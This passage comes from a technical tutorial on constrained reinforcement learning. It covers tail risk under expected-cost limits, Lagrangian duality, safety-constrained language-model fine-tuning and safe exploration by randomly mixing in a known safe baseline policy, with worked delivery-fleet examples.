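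The same problem arises without any lottery. Jung and colleagues describe a car with two routes to its goal, where the route with the lower average cost also has the higher chance of a very large cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the effect in simulated robots that must reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of a run. One standard algorithm averaged 19, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. The robots chose their actions deterministically in these tests, so the spread came from the layouts they met. Banning lotteries would therefore leave much of the problem in place, because it comes from limiting only the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its safety guarantee covers the expected cost and not every run.

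### Limiting the excess instead of the average

Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a utility-constrained Markov decision process, in which the limit applies to the expected value of some function of a run's total cost. They choose the amount by which the total cost X exceeds the budget b:

E[max(X − b, 0)] ≤ 0

Costs below the budget count for nothing here, so a cheap run can't pay for an expensive one.

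To respect such a limit, an agent must track how much of its budget remains. The utility-constrained policies method adds this remaining budget to the state. A neural network estimates the whole distribution of future costs, not only the mean. Training raises a penalty on excess cost while runs keep going over budget. Each training run starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, so that operators can change the budget later without retraining.

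They tested the method on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks with an expected-cost limit of 25. In one task, a small car drives to goals and incurs a cost when it enters a hazard. They trained each version of the agent five times and ran each trained agent 1,000 times, with the following results at the limit of 25.

| Version of the agent | Return | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average cost of those runs |
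|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit, no running balance | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average limit, running balance and random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess limit, running balance and random budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess limit, running balance and fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The two middle rows differ only in the limit. Limiting the excess instead of the average lowered the return by 2% and cut the average excess per run from about 7.6 to 0.6. The return was then 9% lower than in the simplest version, in the top row. The agent still went over budget in nearly one run in ten, although its limit allowed no excess, so the constraint strongly discouraged going over budget during training but did not guarantee that the agent would stay within it.

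On some other tasks, going over budget less often meant losing much more reward. In the harder version of a task where a robot pushes a box, the simplest average-limit agent earned 14.9 and went over budget in 32% of runs. The agent with an excess limit and random budgets went over in 13% of runs but earned only 6.3.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also report that their agent beat every earlier method they tested on all sixteen navigation tasks, and suggest that stricter limits can improve performance even when only the average cost counts. The table gives little support for that suggestion. In the car task, their simplest average-limit agent earned more reward than the full method and also kept its average cost below 25. Most of the advantage over earlier methods in that task probably comes from other parts of the design, such as the network that estimates whole distributions.

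Four months later, Tetteh and Fleming published less encouraging results. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst tenth of runs is within the budget. On a navigation task with many hazards, they tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints, and none of the 16 constrained policies they compared was tail-safe. As the penalties rose, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. Tail control worked much better in simulated running and walking, where the cost is time spent over a speed limit. One running robot had no cost in any test run and still earned a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. Such runs were rare among dense hazards.

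However, Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested the same navigation task, and their fixed-budget agent had an average cost of 1.9. Costs are never negative, so its worst tenth of runs averaged at most 19, which is within the budget. Its return was 23.3, against about 25.5 for the best standard algorithms in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, and it trained for three times as long. The failures on this task therefore seem to come from the methods and the amount of training, not from a limit on what any policy can do.

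### Penalties that grow with the harm

The excess limit is one case of a more general repair, which is to limit

E[h(X)]

where h is a function that rises steeply with the cost X of a run. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, use limits of this form and mention soft thresholds, powers and exponentials as choices of h. This is the expected-loss form from Weber's theorem, which is linear in lotteries, so the interpolation bound still holds, with slack and excess measured in units of h.

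Suppose a safe policy always costs 1 and is worth 40, while a catastrophic policy always costs 10 and is worth 100. The operator sets the limit so that a certain cost of 2 is just acceptable. If h(x) = xᵏ, the slack is 2ᵏ − 1 and the excess is 10ᵏ − 2ᵏ, so the largest safe weight on the catastrophic policy is

w = (2ᵏ − 1)/(10ᵏ − 1)

| Penalty h(x) | Slack | Excess | Largest weight on the catastrophic policy | Value of the lottery |
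|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 8 | 1 in 9 | 46.7 |
| x² | 3 | 96 | 1 in 33 | 41.8 |
| x³ | 7 | 992 | 1 in 143 | 40.4 |
| x⁴ | 15 | 9,984 | 1 in 667 | 40.1 |
| eˣ | 4.7 | 22,019 | 1 in 4,715 | 40.01 |

A steep penalty restricts lotteries between similar policies much less than lotteries that include a far more dangerous one. Suppose the delivery firm penalises the square of the number of accidents, and sets the limit at the average penalty of a single policy with two expected accidents. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the average penalty is 2 for the cautious policy and 12 for the moderate one, and the limit is 6. The firm can then run the moderate policy with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, for a value of 56 instead of 60. But the largest weight it can put on the policy with 1,001 expected accidents falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 250,000.

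The expected value of a steep penalty is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on rare events. Chemingui and colleagues point out that estimates of E[h(X)] from test runs are very noisy when violations are rare, and that the policy keeps changing during training. If a single policy has a catastrophe in one run in 667, almost half of all 500-run tests will contain none. An explicit lottery makes estimation easier because the operator knows the odds of the draw and can test each policy separately.

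Chemingui and colleagues instead compare the costs of recent runs with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour. When the two differ too much, training drops the reward objective and minimises only cost. But their method counts every run over the limit as equally bad, so it controls how often runs exceed the limit but not by how much.

Interpolation doesn't help if the operator tolerates no excess, because even a perfectly safe policy then has no slack, as with a limit of zero accidents. In the example above, the catastrophic policy exceeds a budget of 2 by 8, so tolerating an average excess of 0.1 would allow it a weight of up to 1/80.

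Moghimi and Ávila Pires ran into the same problem in training. With zero tolerance, the penalty can rise when a run goes over budget but can never fall, so the agent becomes too cautious. In the car task with a budget of zero, raising the tolerance from zero to one millionth increased the return from 13.3 to 26.2, while the average cost rose only from 0.8 to 1.5. With a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, the return was 28.4 and the average cost was 1.8.

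A steep penalty makes the lottery unlikely to draw a catastrophic policy, but the operator still has to carry out that policy if it is drawn. To rule this out, the operator must require every policy in the lottery to meet the limit on its own. For the fleet, that means running the cautious policy every year, which lowers the value from 60 to 40.

### When averages are enough

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on how many draws there are. Suppose the firm has 100 depots, each with the same four policies, and a limit of 200 expected accidents in total. If every depot tosses its own coin, the expected total after the coins have landed will usually be between 180 and 220. If one coin decides for all the depots, that total will be either 100 or 300. The firm can fix the expected total at 200 by running the moderate policy at exactly 50 depots, and choosing those depots by lot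 gives each neighbourhood the same chance of the safer policy.

An average is the right standard when only the total matters, as with a pollutant that spreads evenly through a lake. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that it is also right for someone who decides many independent cases at once. In her example, a rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Thoma thinks that someone facing this choice once may reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But a designer who sets the rule for 100 such choices can either save 100 people for certain or save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain rescue then seems unreasonable.

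In her second example, a driverless car has a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 independent cases, the expected number of deaths is 300 if the cars stay and 200 if they change lanes, and changing lanes has only about a 0.7% chance of causing more than 250. So the right attitude to risk depends on whether the car acts on behalf of its user or of the designers and regulators who are responsible for all such cars. Thoma thinks this is a hard question and that either answer has drawbacks.

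Her argument relies on the cases being independent. Flipping a separate coin for each depot averages out the chance in which policy each one gets, but not a danger that affects every depot at once. Suppose icy and mild winters are equally likely, and the moderate policy causes six accidents per depot in an icy winter and none in a mild one, while the cautious policy always causes one. With 50 depots on each policy, the firm still averages 200 accidents a year, but it has 350 in a year with an icy winter and 50 in a year with a mild one.

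Repeating the lottery also does not help when the harm is irreversible, because later good years cannot undo it. A policy with a 1% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 100 years.

### What each person can object to

Even if the total averages out, someone injured by a van gains nothing from safer years in other neighbourhoods. Contractualism, the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, treats such individual complaints as basic. It holds that an action is right if one can justify it to every person it affects, and that small benefits to many people cannot simply add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. Contractualists disagree about whether a person's complaint depends on their prospects before chance decides (the *ex ante* view) or on what happens to them (the *ex post* view).

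*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes a case that Johann Frick uses to defend the first view. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child an independent 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the *ex post* view favours the first vaccine. But if full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives every child an expected value of 9.99 instead of 8. Frick argues that we can justify choosing it even to the children who die, because we did what was best for each child given what we knew.

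Rüger replies with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weak, and makes a bystander choose where he shoots. Shooting at the weak box kills the person inside. Shooting at the other 25 leaves those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If the bystander can see a hostage named Zeta in the weak box, contractualists agree that the bystander must spare her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view favours letting one person die. Rüger finds it implausible that making the glass opaque could change what the bystander should do.

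The *ex post* view also has a problem, since it seems to require paralysing a million children to prevent about 1,000 deaths. Rüger notes that its defenders could appeal to overall well-being in such cases, as Frick does when his own view goes too far. Rüger distrusts this appeal from either side, because a theory that has to be supplemented with other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer contributes little itself.

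Of the two arguments, Frick's is more favourable to lotteries, but it doesn't clearly support the fleet's lottery. It applies when a risk improves the prospects of every person who bears it. A pedestrian who never orders a parcel gains nothing from faster deliveries, and the lottery may double their risk compared with the cautious policy. A limit on total expected accidents does not control who has them. The firm could add a limit on the risk to each person or street. Interpolation still works with these limits, although the strictest one then sets the weight.

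The fleet's lottery also involves a decision that the vaccine does not. If the coin lands on moderate, the firm has to go ahead with a policy it knows is over the limit. Frick requires each step of a procedure to be justifiable when someone takes it, and this step is justifiable only if three expected accidents are acceptable in themselves. If a machine made the draw in secret, everyone would still expect two accidents at the start of the year, but the vans would be just as dangerous. The only difference would be that nobody knew, as with the hostages in the opaque boxes.

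## Lagrange multipliers: the price of safety

For the delivery fleet, the inequality U ≤ 20 + 20C showed that no lottery with at most two expected accidents is worth more than 60. The 20 in front of C works as a price per accident. If the firm charges itself the right price, it can drop the limit and look for the policy worth most after the charge. Mathematicians call such prices Lagrange multipliers. Many methods for training safe systems, including language models, search for the right price.

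### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

The Lagrangian is the utility minus a charge for cost above the limit:

L(π, λ) = U(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of cost. A policy that costs less than the limit gains λ in L for each unit of budget it leaves unused. Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy attains at price λ. With a limit of two accidents, the fleet's policies have the following values of L.

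| Price λ | Idle | Cautious | Moderate | Bold | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 40 | −20 | 80 |

For a feasible policy, the penalty term in L is never positive, so the policy's utility is at most its value of L, which is at most d(λ). Every multiplier λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best feasible utility. The dual problem is to find the multiplier with the lowest bound. For the fleet, this multiplier is 20, and its bound of 60 equals the best lottery's utility, so the duality gap is zero.

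If the firm bars lotteries, the best single policy within the limit is worth 40 but the bound stays at 60, so the gap is 20. The bound doesn't change because a lottery's value of L is the average of its policies' values, which can't exceed the highest of them.

### The price is the slope of the frontier

The fleet's frontier v(b) rises by 20 for each extra accident allowed between 1 and 3, so the multiplier at a limit of 2 is 20. The multiplier measures what a slightly looser limit would be worth. If the firm values the harm from an accident at more than 20, its limit of 2 is too loose. At a corner of the frontier, several multipliers work. At a limit of 1, for example, any multiplier from 20 to 40 gives a gap of zero.

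The link between slope and price explains why the gap closes. The frontier is concave when the cost is convex and the utility is concave, as shown earlier. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at b and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ be the slope of that line, so that for every other limit b′

v(b′) ≤ v(b) + λ(b′ − b)

A policy π cannot be worth more than the frontier at its own cost. Setting b′ = C(π) gives

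U(π) ≤ v(b) + λ(C(π) − b)

which says that L(π, λ) ≤ v(b). This holds for every policy, so d(λ) is at most v(b). We already know that it is at least v(b), so the two are equal.

The argument needs a policy with positive slack because the touching line might otherwise be vertical. Suppose a firm can accept any expected number of accidents x between 0 and 1 and earns 100√x. With a limit of zero, it earns nothing. If it is instead charged λ per expected accident, for any λ above 50, accepting (50/λ)² expected accidents leaves it with 2,500/λ after the charge, so no finite price makes zero accidents the best choice. If some policy has positive slack, b is not at the left edge of the frontier, so the slope at b is finite.

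We can also bound the price. Put a safe policy π₀ with slack δ into L(π, λ) ≤ v(b). Its refund is λδ, so U(π₀) + λδ ≤ v(b), and

λ ≤ [v(b) − U(π₀)] / δ

The cautious policy has slack 1 and gives the bound (60 − 40)/1 = 20, which is exact. The idle policy has slack 2 and gives 60/2 = 30. A safe policy that barely meets the limit gives a very weak bound, because the slack δ is in the denominator.

Ding and colleagues use the bound to confine the search for the optimal multiplier to a finite interval. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy has a value above 1/(1 − γ), so the optimal multiplier is at most 1/((1 − γ)δ).

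We don't know v(b) until we solve the problem. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) replaces it with d(0), the highest utility without any limit. For the fleet, this gives a bound of 60 from the cautious policy and 50 from the idle one, so the idle policy now gives the tighter bound. With several limits, the same argument bounds the sum, over all limits, of each multiplier times the safe policy's slack under that limit.

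### Zero gap without concavity in the action probabilities

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero in every constrained Markov decision process with bounded rewards and positive slack. Their proof combines the concave frontier with the touching-line argument. It covers multiple simultaneous limits and continuous states and actions.

The theorem holds even though expected return is not concave in the action probabilities, as we saw with the van at the river. Duality depends only on which pairs of cost and utility are attainable, not on which action probabilities attain them. The frontier is concave as long as each weighted average of attainable pairs is attained by some policy, and the occupancy measure always gives such a policy.

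The result has practical value because the Lagrangian is itself an expected sum of rewards, apart from the constant λb. Each step earns r − λc instead of r. For a fixed price, maximising L is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and existing methods apply. Paternain and colleagues alternate between solving that problem and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[C(π) − b])

where η is a step size. The price rises when the current policy exceeds the limit and falls when it leaves budget unused.

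A neural network cannot represent every policy, and this reopens the gap a little. Suppose that for any policy some setting of the network comes within ν of it, meaning that in every state the differences between their action probabilities add up to at most ν. Paternain and colleagues show that these errors do not build up without limit over time, because the occupancy measures then differ by at most ν/(1 − γ). If rewards are at most R and costs at most K per step, the value that prices find for the network falls short of the true optimum by at most

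(R + λK) × ν/(1 − γ)

where λ is the right price for a slightly stricter limit. The price appears because the network's version of the best policy may cost a little too much. Leaving room for that error means tightening the limit, and each unit of tightening costs about λ. With R = K = 1, λ = 2, γ = 0.9 and ν = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.3, when total rewards can reach 10. Paternain and colleagues concede that many networks used in practice fail the condition. A network that outputs only the mean and variance of its action, for example, cannot choose between two very different actions with equal probability.

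They tested the method on a grid with two bridges, where the shortest route crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When an exact solver found the best policy for each value of the multiplier, the duality gap vanished. With only one approximate improvement step per value, the gap shrank more slowly. Policies that had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike had larger gaps, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned the task.

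### The right price can give the wrong policy

When the multiplier is 20, L equals 60 for the cautious policy, the moderate policy and every lottery between them. A solver that maximises L may therefore return the moderate policy, which breaks the limit, or the cautious one, which is worth only 40. A solver that looks only for deterministic policies can never return a lottery. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that fixing the multiplier, even at its optimal value, turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one.

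Adjusting the price doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the firm starts with a price of 0 and a step size of 6. Bold is best at that price and exceeds the limit by three accidents, so the price rises to 18. At 18, moderate is best and exceeds the limit by one accident, so the price rises to 24. At 24, cautious is best and is one accident under the limit, so the price returns to 18. The firm then alternates between moderate and cautious forever.

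Averaging over the rounds repairs this. A lottery that draws one of the rounds at random picks moderate and cautious about equally often, which is the best lottery. In general, each round adds at least η times its excess to the price. After T rounds from a starting price of zero, the average excess is therefore at most

λ_T / (ηT)

where λ_T is the final price. The fleet's price never passes 24, so its average excess over 100 rounds is at most 24/600 = 0.04 accidents. By convexity, the lottery over the rounds costs no more than this average.

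The average utility is also close to the optimum. Each round's policy was the best for its multiplier, so its utility can fall below v(b) only when its cost is below the limit. Rounds with costs above the limit offset these shortfalls, up to an error proportional to η. If every policy's cost is within G of the limit, the average utility is at least v(b) − ηG²/2. For the fleet, a step of 0.1 guarantees an average value of at least 59.55, but the average excess may then take about 2,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

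### How many policies the lottery needs

Averaging can produce a lottery over thousands of policies, but with m limits, some optimal lottery uses at most m + 1 deterministic policies. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, credit this result to a 1996 paper by Feinberg and Adam Shwartz.

An optimal lottery needs at most m + 1 deterministic policies, where m is the number of cost limits. To see why, we can plot each deterministic policy as a point whose coordinates are its m costs and its utility. The lotteries fill the solid that these points span, in m + 1 dimensions. The best feasible point must lie on the surface of the solid, since otherwise another lottery with the same costs would have higher utility. A flat face of the surface has at most m dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem, any point on it is a weighted average of at most m + 1 of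 its corners. The fleet has one limit and needs two policies. If it also had a noise limit, three would be enough.

Denardo and colleagues strengthen this for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. They show that one can order the policies in the lottery so that each differs from the next in only one state. With one limit, for example, the two policies might differ only in what a van does at one icy junction.

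When two policies differ in one state, a per-step mixture has the same average rewards and costs as some lottery, though usually with different odds. Suppose a van at its depot can wait a step or leave for good, γ is 1/2, and the van flips a fair coin at every step to decide. Its discounted number of visits to the depot is 4/3, with 2/3 spent on waiting and 2/3 on leaving. A van that always waits makes 2 discounted visits, and one that always leaves makes 1. The matching lottery therefore gives always waiting a weight of (2/3)/2 = 1/3 and always leaving a weight of (2/3)/1 = 2/3.

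If each policy is a large neural network, storing thousands of them is impractical. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier averaging methods can store dozens to hundreds of networks even on simple tasks, and that this number grows in inverse proportion to the error allowed. Their alternative describes each mixed policy by a list of m average measurements, including reward as well as costs, and tries to reduce the distance between that list and a convex target set to zero. In each round, the algorithm trains a new policy to move the list towards the set, recalculates the best weights for all the policies it holds, and deletes any whose weight is zero.

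This method never stores more than m + 1 policies, and Cai and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee fewer. In a navigation task, it used about a tenth of the memory of an earlier method and performed better. However, it only finds a policy that reaches a given target, so optimising a reward requires repeating the procedure for different reward targets.

### Making the last policy good enough to use

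Developers usually want to deploy the final policy that training produces, without keeping a lottery over earlier ones. Updating the policy and the price together can make that final policy poor. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain this with a standard example, whose simplest case has two players and two numbers. One player chooses x to raise the product xy, and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take steps of size α along their own gradients, then

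x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx

and each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α². The pair circles the solution while moving away from it. With α = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

An optimistic method corrects this by anticipating the other player's next move. Instead of the current gradient g_t, it follows 2g_t − g_{t−1}, the value the next gradient would have if it changed by the same amount again. Ding and colleagues prove that with a method of this kind, the last policy converges to an optimum in constrained Markov decision processes. They also analyse a second method, which adds a small bonus for randomness and a small penalty on extreme multipliers so that the problem has a single solution. Judging by their guarantees, halving the error takes roughly 64 times as many steps with the second method but only slightly more with the optimistic one. With either method, training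 against a slightly stricter limit makes the last policy fully satisfy the original limit.

### Language models: one answer as one action

Training a language model to be helpful within a safety limit is a constrained problem with an unusually convenient form. Treat a prompt x as the state and the whole answer y as a single action. The answer ends the episode, so no later states depend on it, and the expected score of a policy is linear in its output probabilities. The van's trouble at the bridge cannot arise. (This applies to the probabilities of whole answers. Averaging two models word by word is still a per-step mixture.)

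Developers usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, to stop training from exploiting flaws in the reward. The objective is then

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r scores helpfulness, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over prompts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is strictly convex in the output probabilities, so the objective is strictly concave. Let h(x, y) be the answer's safety score minus the average score that the developer requires. The limit is E[h] ≥ 0, which is linear, and the Lagrangian is

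E[r + λh] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a given price, this has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and write s(y) for r + λh. Define the tilted policy

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) e^{s(y)/β} / Z

where Z is the average of e^{s(y)/β} over answers from the reference model, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

s(y) = β log[π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Putting this into the Lagrangian turns it into

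β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal. So π_λ is the only maximiser, and the maximum is β log Z. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function

d(λ) = β E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref} e^{(r + λh)/β}]

The dual function's slope at λ is the expected value of h under the tilted policy. Its curvature is the average variance of h within a prompt, divided by β, so the function is convex. If the optimal multiplier is positive, the slope there is zero and the tilted policy meets the safety limit exactly. Each multiplier now has only one optimal policy, so the optimal multiplier is enough to determine the policy we want.

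A small example from Li and colleagues shows how much this depends on β. A prompt has two possible answers, the first with a reward of 1 and the second with a reward of 0. The model may give the first answer with probability at most 0.3, which is also the reference model's probability. With β = 0.05, the correct multiplier is 1, because the penalty then cancels the reward and the model stays at 0.3. With a multiplier of 0.9, the model gives the first answer with probability 0.76, and with 1.1, the probability is 0.05. As β approaches zero, this change becomes a jump from always giving the first answer to never giving it, which is the same problem as in the fleet example.

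### Finding the price before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, noticed that d(λ) can be computed using answers from the reference model alone. Earlier methods adjusted λ during training, so they had to keep retraining the model as λ changed. The one-shot method first collects answers from the reference model, scores them for helpfulness and safety, and uses the scores to minimise d, which is a convex function of a single number when there is one limit. It then trains the model once, with r + λh as the reward. The same scored answers can be reused for a different limit or β.

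Huang and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion weights, using 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and safety. They predicted the gain in safety for eight required margins, then trained the models. The measured gains were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met the required margins. They also prove that an error in the safety score leads to a violation of about the same size, and an error in the helpfulness score to a similar loss of reward.

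The exact solution assumes that training can reach any set of output probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, ask what happens when it can't. Let ν measure how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy, in both its answer probabilities and its divergence from the reference model. If no reward or safety score exceeds M in size, the duality gap for the network is at most

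(M + β + Mλ)ν

where λ is again the right price for a slightly altered limit. This closely resembles the bound of Paternain and colleagues, without the factor 1/(1 − γ), because each episode has only one action.

A small gap does not guarantee that the trained model is nearly safe. Zhang and colleagues bound the errors in reward and safety by multiples of √ν, which is much larger than ν when ν is small. The square root arises because d is almost flat near its minimum, so an error of 0.0001 in the value of d can mean an error of order 0.01 in the multiplier or in the safety of the resulting model.

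Their own multi-shot method starts from the one-shot multiplier, trains the model, measures its actual safety, adjusts the multiplier and trains again. On the same dataset and reference model, they required safety gains ranging from 3 to 9 points. One-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller requirements and overshoot the larger ones, while multi-shot models came closer to the requirements across this range and were more helpful at the same level of safety.

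It is less clear that better multipliers explain the improvement. In the run with a requirement of 9, the safety gains over four rounds were 5.4, 11.3, 11.7 and 11.4, while the multiplier stayed between about 0.81 and 0.84. Such a small change seems unlikely to have doubled the gain, so the extra training probably accounts for much of the improvement. The theory doesn't favour the multi-shot method either, since the one-shot method's guarantee has the same √ν form and depends on fewer properties of d. Zhang and colleagues call for tests on larger models and with more complex constraints.

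### Stability and certified limits

Li and colleagues return to updating the model and the Lagrange multiplier together, but with optimistic steps. They prove that if training can reach any output probabilities, the last model converges to the optimum, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. For a neural network, the last model converges to a region around the optimum whose size depends on approximation and sampling errors.

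In the two-answer example, their optimistic method settled on the right policy while plain updates kept oscillating, but the step sizes were large. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that plain updates would also settle with a multiplier step size below about 0.24 instead of 0.6. In a test on the same 7-billion-weight model, Li and colleagues chose steps large enough to make plain updates unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive rewards, and the plain version ended up less safe. That test applied optimism only to the multiplier and trained the model by a standard method, so the theorem doesn't cover it exactly. The result is evidence that optimism makes training less sensitive to step size, which is useful when each failed run is expensive.

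Latham and Moharrami address errors in the safety score itself. They estimate both scores from people's comparisons of answers, calculate how wrong the safety estimate might be, and tighten the limit by that amount. The tilted policy's expected safety never falls as the multiplier rises, so they can find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving an interval, always keeping the end that meets the tightened limit. With high probability, the policy they return meets the true limit. The proof assumes that the scores are linear in known features and that one can compute averages over all possible answers exactly, which is unrealistic for free text.

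They also point out that comparisons measure only differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the safety score of every answer to one prompt changes no comparison, but it can change whether a model appears to meet an absolute limit. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the model to be safer than the reference model by a set margin, so the added 5 cancels out.

Like other limits on an expected cost, the safety constraint applies to an average, in this case over prompts, so answers to harmless questions that are safer than required can offset unsafe answers to dangerous questions.

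## Learning without breaking the limit by mixing with a known safe policy

A developer can score a language model's stored answers before anyone uses the model, but a delivery firm learns how dangerous a new dispatch plan is only by running it. If the safety limit applies from the first day, the firm must stay within it before it knows how dangerous most of its policies are. It can do this by interpolation, choosing at random each day between a policy it knows to be safe and an unfamiliar one, with the safe policy used on most days. To choose safe odds, it needs only an upper bound on how dangerous the unfamiliar policy is.

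Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study this problem over T rounds, each a complete episode. They measure performance by regret, the total utility lost compared with the best feasible policy in hindsight. If regret is of order √T, the average utility lost per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. They don't let safe rounds offset unsafe ones.

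The learner starts with a baseline policy and an upper bound β on its expected cost, where β is below the limit b. It needs some knowledge of this kind because, without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep every round safe with high probability and also make its average regret vanish, even when there is only one state. Stradi and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this. In many applications the baseline can be to do nothing, as with the idle fleet. Let d = b − β be the baseline's known slack. Its true slack δ is larger if β overestimates the expected cost.

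"Safe" here means that, with high probability, the expected cost in every round is at most b before the draw.

### Confidence bounds, optimism and pessimism

A confidence bound gives a range for an unknown average. If a cost always lies between 0 and L, and n independent runs of a policy have an average cost of m, then with probability at least 1 − p the policy's expected cost is at most

m + L√(ln(1/p)/(2n))

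The margin halves when the number of runs quadruples. A lower bound has the same form with a minus sign.

Learning algorithms often use the favourable end of the range for rewards, treating an uncertain policy as being as good as is consistent with the data. This is called optimism. If the policy is that good, the learner earns a high reward. If not, it observes lower rewards than it estimated, reduces its estimate, and soon switches to another policy.

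To avoid breaking the limit, a safe learner assumes that each policy's cost is at the high end of its plausible range. The policies with the most uncertain costs then look the most dangerous, so a learner that ran only policies it had already shown to be safe might never leave the baseline.

### The mixing rule

Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, avoids this by limiting the probability that it runs an uncertain policy. Each round has four steps.

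1. The learner picks a promising candidate from the policies whose lower cost bounds meet the limit. With high probability, this set includes every feasible policy, so it never excludes the best one. The candidate itself may be infeasible.
2. It calculates an upper bound C̄ on the candidate's expected cost, using the worst costs and transition probabilities that the data leave plausible.
3. If C̄ is at most b, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it runs the baseline with probability (C̄ − b)/(C̄ − β) and the candidate with the remaining probability.
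4. It follows the chosen policy to the end of the episode and updates its estimates.

The third step is to apply the interpolation bound with C̄ in place of the unknown cost, which shows that the expected cost of the lottery is at most b.

Suppose a depot has ten vans, and each can have at most one scrape a day. The firm allows up to two expected scrapes a day and knows that its cautious plan causes at most one. A new plan causes 1.5, but the firm doesn't know this. On the first day C̄ is 10, so the firm runs the cautious plan with probability 8/9 and the new one with probability 1/9. Even if the new plan scraped every van, the expected number of scrapes would be at most 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 2.

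The table shows how the odds change, with a bound at 99.9% confidence. For simplicity, the recorded average is always 1.5.

| Days on the new plan so far | Upper bound C̄ | Chance of the cautious plan | Chance of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 25 | 5.2 | 76% | 24% |
| 100 | 3.4 | 58% | 42% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 30% | 70% |
| 1,400 | 2.0 | 0% | 100% |

The new plan was safe from the start, but the firm can show this only after nearly 1,400 days of running it. Without the lottery it could never have collected those days. (A bound that holds on every day at once, which the full guarantee needs, is somewhat wider.)

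The price of caution is the time spent on the baseline. Before each run of the candidate, the expected number of baseline rounds is

(C̄ − b)/d

which is the candidate's possible excess divided by the known slack. In the example this adds up to about 650 days on the cautious plan. If the firm knew only that the cautious plan caused at most 1.9 scrapes, d would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the total would be about 6,500 days.

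The same ratio explains the regret. After n runs, the possible excess is of order 1/√n. Over T rounds this adds up to a total of order √T, so the learner runs the baseline for about √T/d rounds. The original analysis gave a regret of order √T/d² for d below 1. Zuo and Stradi improved this to √T/d by counting a candidate's possible excess only in proportion to how often the learner runs it.

### Extra optimism to make up for dilution

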